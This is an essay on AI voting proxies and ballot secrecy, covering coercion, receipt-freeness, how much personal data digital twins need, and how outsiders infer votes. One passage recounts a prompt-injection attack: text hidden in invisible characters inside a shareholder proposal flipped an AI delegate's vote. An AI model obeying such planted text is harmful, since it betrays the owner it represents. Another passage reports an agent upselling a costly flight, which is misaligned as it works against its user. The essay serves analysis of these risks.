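# Ballot secrecy and inspectable AI voting proxies

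## The secret ballot and the AI voting proxy

An AI voting proxy is software that decides and casts votes for one person, its owner, based on what it has learned about her. It needs a good deal of information about her politics to vote as she would, and she has little reason to rely on it unless she or someone she trusts can check what it does. In a secret election, by contrast, nobody can check how a particular citizen voted once her ballot is in the box, and she cannot prove to anyone how she voted even if she wants to.

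Suppose a tenant's city will soon vote on a rent cap. Her AI proxy has handled local measures for two years, and she asks it how it will vote on this one. The answer is yes, and the reasons given are a complaint she once dictated about a rent increase and her support for a similar measure the year before. Her landlord wants to know too, and her lease is up for renewal in March. He can ask her to repeat the question while he watches the screen, so he doesn't have to break into anything to find out.

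### Three levels of secrecy

Research on electronic voting divides vote secrecy into three properties of increasing strength. According to *An Overview of End-to-End Verifiable Voting Systems* (Ali and Murray, 2016), each property includes the weaker ones.

Vote privacy, which many papers call ballot secrecy, means that others cannot learn how someone voted unless that person chooses to show them. Putting a folded paper ballot in a box with three hundred others is enough. The usual formal test imagines two elections that differ only in that two voters have swapped their votes. The votes are private if an observer can't tell the elections apart. Even a perfect system leaks some information through the result, since a unanimous result in a precinct reveals how everyone there voted. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that the standard definitions leave this kind of leak aside.

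Receipt-freeness means that voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to. A common breach is a voter sending a phone photo of their marked ballot to someone who has promised to pay for it. Software can also produce such proof by accident. *Secrecy and Verifiability* (2026), an introduction to electronic voting, describes a simple scheme that encrypts each vote using random numbers. Outsiders cannot read the encrypted vote, but a voter who keeps the random numbers can give them to a buyer, who encrypts a "yes" with the same numbers and checks whether the result matches the voter's encrypted ballot. Paper elections are also vulnerable if officials publish the individual ballots. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* describes how a coercer can assign each voter a pattern of votes in advance, choosing from more than a million patterns if there are twenty yes-or-no questions, and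 then look for it among the published ballots.

Coercion resistance means that voters can disobey a coercer without the coercer finding out, even if they interact with him while voting. A coercer here is anyone who tries to control a vote by threat or payment. Postal voting is well known to be vulnerable to coercion. A man who watches his wife fill in her ballot at the kitchen table and then posts it himself doesn't need a receipt to know how she voted. *RemoteVote and SAFE Vote* (2021), a paper on postal voting, classes the surrender of a marked ballot and signed envelope as a failure of coercion resistance because receipt-freeness assumes that the voter had a private moment in which to vote, and a voter in this position has none.

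The definition in *Risk-Limiting Tallies* (2019) requires that, for every choice the voter might want to make, she has a strategy that gets that vote cast without the attacker being able to tell, whatever the attacker does. Her strategy must therefore work against tactics she did not foresee. It must also work against coercers who never learn her vote. Ali and Murray list three such tactics from earlier work by Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson: keeping her from voting, taking over her voting credentials, and making her vote at random. These requirements are hard to define formally. *Secrecy and Verifiability* reports that Haines and Smyth examined four prominent attempts and found only one suitable.

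People can waive most kinds of privacy, but ballot secrecy is compulsory because a voter who is allowed to prove her vote can be pressured to prove it. Suppose a city voting on a rent cap gave an official slip, stating how the holder voted, to anyone who asked for one. Tenants who voted against the cap would volunteer their slips to the landlord, who would then ask the others for theirs. He could mostly guess how a tenant who refused had voted, so refusing would be about as risky as voting for the cap, and the safe course would be to vote as he wished and show him the slip. *Is your vote truly secret?* (2023) traces the recognition of the secret vote as a human right, in Article 21 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, to such threats and bribes. The older remedy was the Australian ballot of the 1850s, a standard printed paper that the voter marks alone in a booth, inside a public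 room where officials can see that no one is with her, so she can't let anyone watch her vote even if she wants to.

### The four parts of a proxy

An AI voting proxy has four parts, none of them equivalent to a voting booth. The preference record stores the interviews, statements, past choices and notes that the proxy uses to work out its votes. The model, today usually a large language model of the kind behind chatbots, takes the record and the text of a measure and produces an answer. A model built to answer as a particular person would is called a digital twin, and using one is one way to make a proxy. A decision rule determines when the proxy votes alone and when it asks its owner first. A log records the votes it has cast, often with reasons.

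One system already works this way, although its agents debate and rank statements rather than vote in elections. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where an agent interviews its user and keeps what it learns in a free-text memory file, which a language model uses to write opinions. The user sets a timer, and each time it fires, the agent looks through the open discussions and joins those it rates the memory file as sufficient for. Users can edit everything the agent has produced, and a weekly email directs them to the recent action that another model scores as most likely to have misrepresented them. When the paper appeared in May 2026, the platform had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

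Inspection includes reading the preference record, asking the proxy test questions and reading its log. The owner can inspect the proxy, and so can anyone else who gets access. The provider (the company or public body that runs the proxy or stores its data) may have access from the start. The table assumes that no technical or legal barrier prevents inspection.

| Reader | Preference record | Model, through test questions | Decision rule | Log of votes |
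|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | What the proxy knows about her, and what it has wrong | How it will vote on a coming measure | When it will act without asking | What it did in her name |
| Provider | Her opinions in her own words | Her likely answer to any question | Which issues she leaves to the software | Her votes, next to those of every other customer |
| Auditor | Whether the votes rest on things she really said | Error rates, and slants that many proxies share | Whether the proxy asks when it ought to | Whether votes match the record |
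| Coercer | Views to punish, and private matters to threaten her with | How she will vote on the measure he cares about | Which votes she is unlikely to look at | Whether she obeyed |
| State | The political opinions of a named citizen | Whom to expect as an opponent of a policy | Which citizens are paying attention to an issue | A voting history by name |

The auditor and the coercer want much the same access, with the useful difference that an auditor can often work with many proxies at once and no names, while the coercer needs a particular person's proxy. Gudiño-Rosero's doctoral thesis, *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), warns that the state could also use a system designed to represent citizens to monitor, influence or control them, especially in a country sliding towards authoritarian rule.

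### A leaked ballot and a leaked proxy

Princeton CITP's *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (2026) describes how a researcher used an AI coding agent to re-identify real ballots after Georgia's May 2026 primary. The researcher gave the agent each county's public list of early voters and the public record of every ballot cast, without names. The agent then used an already published flaw in how the system shuffled the ballots to undo the shuffling. This breach is serious but limited, because a ballot contains only a voter's answers, on one occasion, to questions somebody else chose. Anyone who reads it has to guess at the voter's other views.

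A proxy resembles a mathematical function in that it takes a question and returns an answer. Tantum Collins writes in *Democracy on Mars 3* that personalised AI tools, at their simplest, would predict how someone responds to prompts such as whether they support a policy or which candidate they prefer. Whoever holds a copy chooses the prompts. A landlord with a copy of his tenant's proxy can ask about the rent cap, next year's property tax, whether she would join a tenants' union, and whether she would drop her support for the cap in return for a new boiler. She has never had to answer the last two questions in an election, and she may never have considered them.

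An AI proxy that casts its owner's vote threatens ballot secrecy more than a model that only predicts it. Gudiño-Rosero trained language models on the choices Brazilian volunteers made between pairs of proposals from the two main candidates in the 2022 presidential election, and the models correctly predicted about 70 to 77% of the choices they had not seen. If a model that accurate leaked, someone could use it to make a decent guess at a voter's choices, but the voter could plausibly deny the guess was right. She loses much of that deniability when the model votes for her. Unless she steps in, anyone who runs the same model on the same record and the same measure should get the same vote, apart from any randomness in the model's output. This is true even if the proxy is wrong about what she thinks.

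### Where the idea came from

César Hidalgo, who studies how data can support collective decisions, dates his version, which he called augmented democracy, to a conversation in Santiago on 11 January 2018. In his TED talk *A bold idea to replace politicians*, he argues that direct democracy suffers from a shortage of attention, or "cognitive bandwidth", which better communication does nothing to relieve. In the 114th US Congress, the House considered more than 6,000 bills and the Senate more than 3,000. Hidalgo proposed giving every citizen a software senator. People would give this avatar data on their reading habits or social media and choose a prediction algorithm from an open market. They could then audit the result and either let it act on its own or have it ask them before each decision.

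In *Augmented Democracy*, his answers to common questions about the idea, Hidalgo wants each user's data kept in a personal store that no central platform controls, and the twin's decisions visible only to that user. This would provide vote privacy but not receipt-freeness, because the user can show someone else whatever she sees on her screen. That hardly matters for the unofficial experiments he had in mind, since few people will pay for a vote that doesn't count.

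In the same year Umberto Grandi, a computer scientist in Toulouse, proposed "voting avatars" whose votes would count. *Agent-Mediated Social Choice* (Grandi, 2018) tells a short story about Sylvia, whose avatar a central authority has authorised to vote for her. It has trained for years on her monthly votes, her emails and her social media conversations. One morning it proposes a vote on "global freezing" and offers her a summary of its reasons, extracts from her emails with a friend and a list of her earlier decisions on related issues. It also shows a yellow warning that this vote clashes with positions she took a couple of months before. Grandi's closing list of open problems includes data protection and also vote buying, which he connects to the quantity of data on people's views and votes that such platforms would generate. He hoped that cryptography might help, and thought it might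 be easier to apply to software agents than to people. The list also includes the need for avatars to explain themselves convincingly to their owners. Sylvia's morning summary does that, but it would also give a vote buyer excellent evidence of how she voted.

Later proposals have mostly been bolder. In *AI and Lossy Bottlenecks* (2023), which draws on work with Collins, Bruce Schneier imagined a phone that votes continually in its owner's name, and called the privacy concerns "considerable". In AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), Schneier and Nathan Sanders pictured a legislature of millions of proxies that debate and vote on laws. Each proxy would act alone when its owner's past behaviour made her position clear, and otherwise ask her. Schneier and Sanders worry about proxies that misread their owners or favour the company that built them, about hackers, and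 about citizens who forget how to argue, but they do not list bribery. Swissinfo's *Digital citizens could shake up democracy in Switzerland and beyond* describes a more cautious design by the economists Hans Gersbach and César Martinelli. Citizens' AI twins vote first, officials publish the totals as a kind of informed poll, and citizens then confirm or change their own twin's choice. Electoral authorities would coordinate the twins, so the state would be very close to the preference records. Outside public elections, BeTrueCore's *Vitalik Buterin proposes that AI votes for us* reports that Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, suggested "AI stewards" in February 2026 for online organisations whose members vote through blockchain software.

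### Why people want to look inside

AI voting proxies are not reliable enough to be sealed so that nobody, including their owners, can inspect them. If they were, sealing them would be the simplest way to protect ballot secrecy.

The most common fault is plain error. Models that predict 70 to 77% of choices get roughly a quarter of them wrong. In the Brazilian data, accuracy was higher for participants who described themselves as younger, liberal and college-educated, so a good average can hide poor accuracy for everyone else. On Habermolt, Low and colleagues found a discussion in which 36 of the 54 opinions that agents wrote unsupervised began with the same phrase, though almost all of those agents had a substantial memory of their user. The model's own habits seem to have displaced what was particular to each user. An owner who read only her own agent's opinion would probably not have noticed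 a problem.

An agent can be biased even when it has honest instructions and plenty of information. *Et Tu, Brute?* (2026) tested personal agents that give economic advice under fourteen different levels of access to the user's data. In one example, an agent instructed to act in the user's best interest found three emails about finance in the inbox, inferred that the user would pay more, and recommended a $601 business-class seat although a $91 ticket was available. A political proxy could similarly stereotype its owner based on a few stray facts, and the owner would not see the alternatives it rejected.

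AI voting proxies can also be tampered with. Free Systems' *I Built Myself an AI Delegate—And Then I Broke It* recounts a political scientist's attack on their own AI delegate. Given a statement of political principles, the delegate recommended voting no on a shareholder proposal about human rights at Microsoft, for the reasons its owner would have given. The owner then hid a message in the proposal, in characters that software can read but people cannot see, claiming that large investors supported it. The delegate switched to yes. The attack took about ten minutes, although current models often catch this trick. Campaigns may not need hidden text to influence delegates. The essay imagines a 2028 California housing measure whose drafters have tested each phrase against the major models, much as campaigns now test slogans on focus groups.

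The damage also extends beyond one owner. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) observes that when many people delegate to the same model, one failure or bias affects every vote that passes through it. The losing side in an election therefore has a legitimate interest in how the winners' proxies work. The paper's voting design gives up ballot secrecy after the count so that anyone can fully audit the tally.

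Detecting these faults requires inspection. An owner can find errors by comparing the proxy's log with what she would have done. An auditor can detect bias by putting the same question to many proxies, and someone can detect tampering by rewording a measure and checking whether the answer flips. The landlord could use the same log to see how his tenant's proxy voted, and could reword measures to test how firm the tenant's views are.

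### Thousands of votes a year

With three or four measures on a ballot, the tenant could avoid the problem by asking the proxy for advice, deleting the conversation and voting by hand in a booth. This becomes impractical as the number of votes rises. Hidalgo's 9,000 bills, spread over the two years of a Congress, come to about 4,500 a year. At ten minutes each, they would take a citizen 750 hours a year, or nearly nineteen full working weeks.

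The number of votes could be higher still if the public had to direct a very capable AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that people may gradually lose their influence over society as AI replaces them in its institutions. Its proposed remedies include AI delegates that represent people's interests accurately and can keep up with the pace of competition. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats collective control of AI, in both development and use, as a problem in social choice, the theory of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. Combining the two ideas would have the public steer a powerful system by voting on what it may do, which projects come first and what risks it may run. Nobody knows how many votes that would take, but the system would work every day and raise new questions faster than elections could settle them, so thousands a year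 seems a modest estimate.

Proxies would cast nearly all of those votes, so a leaked copy of a proxy would nearly always predict the real vote. A year's log would also be long enough to identify its owner from her voting pattern even with her name removed, much as a vote buyer recognises a marked ballot. A coercer would also have more to gain. Controlling enough proxies in an ordinary election wins an office for a few years, but here it would give the coercer a continuing share in directing the AI. An owner with no time to cast these votes herself would also have no time to check them all. If she read one log entry each day, she would see about one vote in twelve. Other people or other software would have to do most of the checking, and they would need some access to the proxy.

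## How much personal data an accurate proxy needs

A landlord, an auditor or a provider who opens a proxy can learn more or less about its owner depending on what someone chose to store in it. Grandi's Sylvia gave her avatar years of emails and social media conversations, but research on digital twins gives only weak support to the idea that a proxy needs such material to vote as its owner would. A proxy does need political information about its owner, but a modest number of relevant answers seems to provide most of the accuracy, and very long files have added surprisingly little.

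### How to read an accuracy figure

A proxy that gets 70% of its owner's answers right may be good or useless, depending on how often a guess would be right and how often the owner would give the same answer twice. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) measured both in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. In their study, 1,052 US adults talked to an AI voice interviewer for about two hours and then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes to politics, religion, family and institutions. A language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's current version) then predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey's questions without seeing their answer to the question being predicted.

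| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| A short paragraph the person wrote about herself | 59.7% |
| Demographic details | 60.4% |
| A random fifth of the interview | 67.1% |
| The interview, cut down to bullet points | 68.7% |
| Her answers to other survey questions | 69.3% |
| The full interview | 69.4% |
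| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |

Two weeks later the participants took the survey again and gave the same answer 79.5% of the time, which is a rough ceiling on a twin's accuracy. A model could beat it by always picking the answer that a wavering person gives most often, but none in the study did. Researchers often divide a twin's score by this retest figure, which turns 69.4% into a "relative accuracy" of 87%, even though the twin still gets about three answers in ten wrong.

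### Demographics and party

The Brazilian models described earlier needed very little personal data about the people whose choices they predicted. In that experiment, which Gudiño-Rosero first published with Grandi and Hidalgo in 2024, 267 volunteers made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 policies, about 33 choices each. The researchers trained each model on half of the volunteers and tested it on the other half. For each person in the test half, they gave the model only a short profile, such as a 26-year-old liberal man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro. The best model, LLaMA-2, predicted 76.7% of these people's choices correctly, compared with 50% for random guessing.

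Some of that score probably reflects which proposals were popular with everybody, since the models had learned from other people's choices among the same 67. But it also reflects more than party loyalty. The researchers compared the models with a rule that volunteers always choose proposals from the candidate on their own political side. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one that was not in it, the rule predicted 71% of the choices correctly and every model at least 80%. The rule gave no answer when both proposals came from the same candidate, but the models were still right 65 to 77% of the time.

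These are old models, from 2023 and 2024, and their exact scores are weak evidence about current ones. Some of their answers also depended on which proposal came first, a fault that would matter in an election. In the worst cases, a model gave the same answer in both orders less than 70% of the time.

In elections between parties, the most useful fact about a voter is which party they identify with. Holtdirk, Assenmacher and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Convenience Samples*, predicted how Germans voted in 2017 from survey items including party identification, age, income, religion and views on immigration. Party identification was by far the strongest predictor, and every method predicted less accurately without it. With plenty of representative data, language models trained for the task only matched ordinary statistical classifiers.

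A proxy built on demographics reveals little new about its owner, since a landlord already knows his tenant's approximate age and address, but it votes as somebody like her would. Park and colleagues found that their demographic simulations agreed with the actual person 61% of the time and with a simulation given no information about her 75% of the time. When interviews and survey answers were added, the simulations agreed with the person 73% of the time and with the uninformed simulation 64% of the time. The richer data also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served political groups from 7.9 percentage points to 5.2, about the same as the gap in how consistently those groups answered the survey themselves. Owners whose opinions are unusual for their age and neighbourhood would therefore lose the most from a proxy based only on those facts.

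### Asking about policies directly

A proxy can also store its owner's policy views without storing who she is. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested a very small record of such views. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash six numbers for each of 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election: a position from 1 to 11 on taxes and social services, on immigration, and on climate versus growth, and the importance of each issue from 1 to 5. They then asked Gemini which party the person should vote for.

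They compared its advice with a formula of the sort that voting advice websites use:

fit with party j = −Σ wᵢ · |xᵢ − zᵢⱼ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢⱼ is where experts place party j on that issue, and wᵢ is how much the voter cares about it. A voter at 9 on immigration who rates the issue's importance at 5 loses 10 points of fit with a party at 7, and 30 with a party at 3. The best party has the smallest total loss across all issues.

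Gemini chose the formula's party for just under 70% of voters. Its choice fitted better than the party they had voted for in just over half of cases and worse in about 12%; for most of the rest, it was the same party. People have reasons for choosing a party that three issues can't capture, so these results don't show that Gemini understood the voters better than they understood themselves. It is more useful to compare Gemini with the formula, which had the same six numbers. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while the formula recommended it to about 20%. For the left-wing party Die Linke, the figures were under 2% and 5%. Atkinson and Saproza suspect that the difference comes from the model's training data or from where it places the parties. If they are right, more data on each voter would not remove the bias. A published formula would let anyone see where a recommendation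 came from.

Six numbers are too few for a proxy that votes on rents, policing and school budgets. Existing voting advice tools suggest a more realistic size. The Swiss site Smartvote, described in *Recommender Systems for Democracy* (2025), has a full questionnaire of 75 questions, of which 60 concern specific policies, 7 broad values and 8 the federal budget. A shorter version has the 30 policy questions that the designers consider most important. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026), a survey of the field, describes questionnaires in which software chooses each question based on earlier answers, balancing the length of the questionnaire against the accuracy of the final advice. Once a tenant has said that she wants much stricter rent control, a second question about rents may add little, so the software can ask about something else.

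Past choices may guide a proxy better than written instructions. In an experiment on AI agents that choose for people, *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) found that about three-quarters of subjects conveyed their preferences at least as well through choices they had made as through a description of what they wanted. Subjects who chose the agent that followed their description expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Owners may therefore misjudge what their proxies need to know, and might give a long and private account of themselves when thirty practice votes would have worked as well.

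### Two hours of conversation

The interviews in Park and colleagues' study were designed to be intimate. The interviewer asked people for their life stories, including childhood and relationships, and whether they, their family or their friends had ever been arrested. The average transcript was 6,491 words long. Accuracy was nine points higher with the interviews than with demographic data.

With a random 80% of the transcript removed, accuracy was still 67.1%, so about three-quarters of that gain remained. A 24-minute interview might not do as well, since the remaining fifth held fragments from every part of the conversation, but a short interview on chosen topics might do better. The bullet-point version lost less than a point of accuracy, so the participants' own wording hardly mattered. A provider could therefore delete the recording and transcript once it had a summary, but a bullet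 point about a brother's arrest is as useful for blackmail as the sentence it came from.

Ordinary survey answers were also as useful as the interview. Interviews better predicted people's background, work, religion and well-being, while surveys better predicted their attitudes, which are closer to what a proxy has to vote on. Even a two-hour interview directly answered only about one in ten survey questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten. Neither source improved predictions of what people did in economic games with real money. A vote on a tax that the proxy's owner will have to pay may resemble those games more than an opinion survey.

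Three of the researchers later founded Simile, which develops such simulations, but they designed the study and collected the data before the company existed. Less favorable results come from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans each answered over 500 questions, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. In encouraging early tests, twins built from it were 71.7% accurate, about 88% of the retest figure. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) then invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes and gave the twins the same questions.

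They scored each answer by its closeness to the human's, as a share of the scale's range, so a twin one step off on a seven-point scale gets 0.833. Twins with the full file averaged 0.748, compared with 0.746 for twins with only 14 demographic facts, 0.734 for a model with no personal data, and 0.629 for random answers. The full file helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between twins' and humans' answers was 0.197 with the full file and 0.145 with demographics alone. Both correlations are weak, and they were lower still on political questions. Newer models did no better, and a summary a tenth as long worked about as well as the full file.

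The twins' disappointing results are partly explained by the data they were given. Of the roughly 500 questions, 279 came from personality tests and 85 measured cognitive ability. The 14 demographic facts already included party and ideology. The twins had a lot of personal data, but little of it concerned the questions they had to answer. Park and colleagues' survey answers, by contrast, came from the same questionnaire as the answers the model had to predict.

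Irrelevant data may be only part of the problem, however. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 behavioural studies from Twin-2K-500 and found that digital twins could reproduce average effects while giving little information about which individuals differed from the average. They added a study of how Democrats and Republicans think the other side sees them, where knowing a person's party should make prediction much easier. Richer profiles and newer models improved some results in that study, but did not reliably reduce the number of people a researcher would still have to ask.

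A survey company may be content with a good average, which would stay the same if someone shuffled the digital twins' answers among their owners. In a vote on a rent cap, a city could likewise get the correct result from proxies that misrepresented many tenants, if their errors cancelled out, but those tenants would still have good reason to complain.

One remedy is to select relevant answers from the file instead of adding to it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes software that identifies what the answer to a new question might depend on, then searches a person's past answers for evidence on those points. The software was tested on product prices, not politics. This approach would limit the data the model receives at each vote, but the owner's full archive would still exist, and somebody could steal it or demand it.

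### Messages and running memory

A message archive is the easiest record to build because the owner has already written it, but it is the hardest to limit because it mixes her politics with her health, her money and other people's secrets. Research on chat histories is mostly about whether models can detect a political identity, which is much easier than voting on a particular measure.

In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), scripted users revealed an identity over seven turns, and the researchers then asked chatbots to place them on a political scale from 0 to 10. The chatbots treated four statements as evidence of a general political identity as well as a view on the topic. A proxy that did the same could use a tenant's complaints about her rent to decide her vote on immigration. Messages without political content are no safer a basis. *Interaction Context Often Increases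 Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) asked participants to rate what a chatbot had inferred about their views, and printed two sample responses. In one, the chatbot inferred a practical, centrist outlook from a concern for accurate data. In the other, it said the conversation gave it no basis for a guess, which seems the better answer.

Continuous memory is a smaller version of the archive, containing only what the software selects to keep. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) put typical Republican or Democratic opinions into ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions, then asked eight questions on unrelated topics. The answers shifted to suit the user's apparent politics, and some recommended going to church. So memory changes a model's answers, but a shift towards a party stereotype is poor evidence that the model has captured an individual's views.

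On Habermolt, the deliberation platform from the previous section, agents do not always rely on the memory file alone. When a user sends her agent to a particular discussion, it first interviews her in depth on that topic and afterwards updates the file. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within each discussion were. Software turned each text into a list of numbers and compared the lists, with 1 meaning the closest possible match. Opinions from memory alone averaged 0.745, and opinions that followed a topic interview averaged 0.649. Agents that users ran on their own systems, presumably with a wider range of models and longer profiles, scored 0.747. Longer memory files did not make opinions more distinctive either. The correlation between the length of a file and the similarity of the resulting opinion to others was slightly positive, at 0.15.

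None of this measures accuracy, because an agent that invented views at random would also look diverse, and two tenants who want the same rent cap for the same reason ought to have similar opinions. The interview figure also rests on only 33 opinions, compared with 766 from memory, and people who sit through an interview may have more unusual things to say. Longer files may likewise belong to a narrower group of users. Low and colleagues could not check the opinions against what users would have written themselves, and too few users corrected their agents for the corrections to indicate accuracy.

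The Twin-2K-500 results make the suspicious reading more likely, because Peng and colleagues had the humans' answers to compare with the twins'. The twins' answers varied less than the humans' on 154 of 164 outcomes. Even with 500 answers per person to draw on, the twins differed from the real person's answer by an average of 0.252 of the scale, but from the answer of a model with no personal data by only 0.175.

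One advantage of memory over a single interview is that it can record changes in a person's views. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) makes this argument for market research panels, in which firms ask the same people about their values and opinions repeatedly over years. A short list of dated answers would give a proxy the same benefit, as long as someone asked the owner to update them.

### Asking again for each issue

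A proxy could work without a permanent file by asking its owner a few questions before each vote and then deleting the answers. The closest test so far is reported in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago. An agent briefly interviewed each of 746 Americans on one topic in AI safety, such as privacy, and then spoke for that person in a group discussion to divide a budget among four priorities. Participants generally agreed that the agent had represented their opinions accurately and had said nothing they would not have said. They rated their satisfaction with being represented at 6.9 out of 10, compared with 7.6 for taking part in the discussion themselves and 6.1 for giving their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone.

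Participants' approval is weaker evidence than a comparison with their own votes, since a fluent agent may sound right even when it gets their priorities slightly wrong. But the study gives another reason to prefer fresh questions. After the agents' discussion, participants moved an average of 13.9 percentage points of their own preferred budget from one priority to another. Some of this must be the ordinary inconsistency that Park and colleagues found over two weeks, but some is probably people changing their minds, which a file written beforehand would have missed.

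Answering three questions per vote, at ten seconds each, would take an owner 37.5 hours a year for 4,500 votes, or about 43 minutes a week. That is a twentieth of the 750 hours that voting by hand would take, but still more than most people are likely to give. Per-issue questions could replace the file for the few dozen votes an owner cares about most. For the rest, the proxy would need some general positions to work from.

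### Which data to keep

Data minimisation means collecting only what a task needs and keeping it no longer than necessary. For a proxy, the best data to collect are the owner's dated answers to policy questions, how much each issue matters to her, and a sample of choices she has made herself. Smartvote's 30 to 75 questions are a sensible starting number, although its designers chose them to match voters with candidates, and votes on individual measures may require more. Party identification is worth storing for party elections, but on single measures it can lead the model to vote as the party would, even when the owner disagrees.

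So far, there isn't a good case for giving a proxy personality tests or message archives. A life-story interview is harder to rule out, because in Park and colleagues' study it raised accuracy about 3.5 points above what survey answers achieved alone. If that gain carried over to 4,500 votes a year, it would correct nearly 160 of them. Some owners would share their life story for that gain, but others would rather forgo the corrections than let a provider learn about something like an arrest. An interview limited to policy might recover part of the gain without the family history, but the provider would have to delete the notes afterwards. Habermolt's agents add the notes to the memory file, so each interview increases the personal data stored there.

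A small record mainly protects the proxy's owner from threats unrelated to the vote. Her landlord could no longer find her brother's arrest or her medical bills in it, but he could still find her answer about rent control, which is what he wanted and which an accurate proxy could not easily do without. Asking her in the week of the vote and then deleting her answer would give him less time to read it. He would have to be in the room when she was asked, or get hold of the log afterwards.

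## What outsiders can learn without opening the proxy

A landlord with no access to his tenant's proxy can still guess how she votes. He knows roughly what she earns, he may have seen the sticker on her car, and if she writes online under her own name, he can paste her posts into a chatbot and ask. He could do all of this if she had no proxy, so only the harm the proxy adds should count against it.

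### How secret votes are today

In almost every US state, public records show who voted, though not how. Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse (2023), in *Privacy Violations in Election Results*, speak of "vote revelation" when someone can link a choice on an anonymous ballot to a name in those records. This happens when everyone in a reporting group votes the same way. If all ten people who voted in person in a precinct chose Trump, the published results and the list of names together give away all ten. The expected number of people exposed in a group of N voters is

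E[R] = N · Σ wₕᴺ

where wₕ is the chance that a randomly chosen member of the group supports candidate h. With two candidates and 70% support for the leader, a group of ten exposes 0.28 people on average, and a group of thirty exposes fewer than 0.001.

Kuriwaki and his colleagues counted the voters whose choices could be exposed in Maricopa County, Arizona, where 2,089,563 people voted in 2020. The county's ordinary results, broken down by precinct and voting method, exposed at least one choice of 1,088 voters. Publishing every ballot without names would have raised the number to 3,492, or 0.17% of voters. Of those, 86% had cast provisional ballots or ballots limited to federal offices, both of which are rare. In the 2022 primary, when a third as many voters were spread over the same number of precincts, the risk was two to five times higher.

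By this strict standard, nearly every vote in the county stayed secret, but an outsider can still use the same results to make informed guesses about how people voted. In another example from the paper, twenty people in a precinct vote by post, nineteen for Trump and one for Biden. An analyst who knows only the totals would give each of the twenty a 95% chance of having voted for Trump, without any AI. He would guess wrong only about the Biden voter, who has the most reason to hide her vote from her neighbours. Because she knows her own vote, she can tell from the totals that the other nineteen voted for Trump.

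### Mary and her landlord

Mainz, Sønderholm and Uhrenfeldt (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and the secret ballot*, argue that AI can now guess how people voted well enough to undo much of what the secret ballot was for. They focus on what happens after an election, when neighbours and colleagues may shun someone for her vote ("social ostracism") and an employer or landlord may fire or evict her for it ("social punishment"). Neither requires proof of how she voted. If people treat a confident inference as they would a published vote, she is no better off than under open voting.

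Their example is Mary, who rents a flat in St. John's Apartments, a building whose devout landlord wants Catholic tenants. After a state referendum on banning same-sex marriage, he hires a data company to find out how his tenants voted. The company buys the public list of who took part, collects the tenants' social media profiles, buys more data from other firms and runs a model on it. The model gives a 92% chance that Mary opposed the ban, and a high chance that every other tenant who voted supported it. In one version, the landlord tells the other tenants, who stop speaking to her and offering her lifts to Mass, and after three months she moves out. Mary did oppose the ban. The tenants never learn that for certain, but the difference between 92% and 99% doesn't matter to them. In the other version, the landlord keeps the report to himself and evicts her on a pretext, such as a slightly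 late rent payment.

Mainz and colleagues give three replies to the objection that employment and tenancy law has protected people like Mary all along. No tenancy law makes the neighbours talk to her, a landlord can get round the law by lying about his reasons, as employers do when they fire pregnant women, and some voters are neither tenants nor employees. The point about lying is the strongest, because it also applies to any new law against punishing people for their votes. The last point matters for shopkeepers, for example, since John Stuart Mill, whom the paper quotes, listed customers alongside landlords and employers as the people who had coerced British voters.

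They leave vote buying aside, since even a very accurate prediction can't assure a buyer that this particular seller voted as agreed.

The argument about Mary's neighbours seems right to me-too obvious to need AI, even; people have always shunned each other on suspicion.

AI's contribution would be greater accuracy, but the paper's evidence for that is thinner. It says that inferences about past votes can approach 100% accuracy, but its most striking figure, from a prediction tool by The Economist and YouGov, is a 97% chance that one very specific person votes Democratic: a married, college-educated Black atheist in a Midwestern city who speaks Spanish and doesn't believe in reincarnation. Her race and religion probably account for most of that 97%. Mary's case is also easier than it looks because she had posted her progressive views on political forums, so the company found some of her opinions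 there instead of inferring them.

### Which voters are predictable

Basic facts about a person predict her vote less accurately than many people assume. Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, trained models on American election surveys from 1952 to 2020. The models predicted 63.9% of votes between the two main presidential candidates from age, gender, race, education and income. Adding religion, marital status, home ownership and similar details raised this only to 67.4%, and neither figure improved noticeably over the seven decades.

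Accuracy rose when the models were also given the party a voter identified with, reaching at least 90% in most elections since 1996. Adding the voter's positions on the issues improved the average by only half a percentage point. The pattern was similar in Germany, where accuracy fell by about 31 points when Holtdirk and colleagues scrambled the party identification in their data, roughly four times the drop from scrambling age. An outsider who wants to predict a presidential vote should therefore look for the voter's party. In a state like Georgia, the public list for a primary is free and shows which party's ballot each person took, though this is an imperfect guide to the party they identify with.

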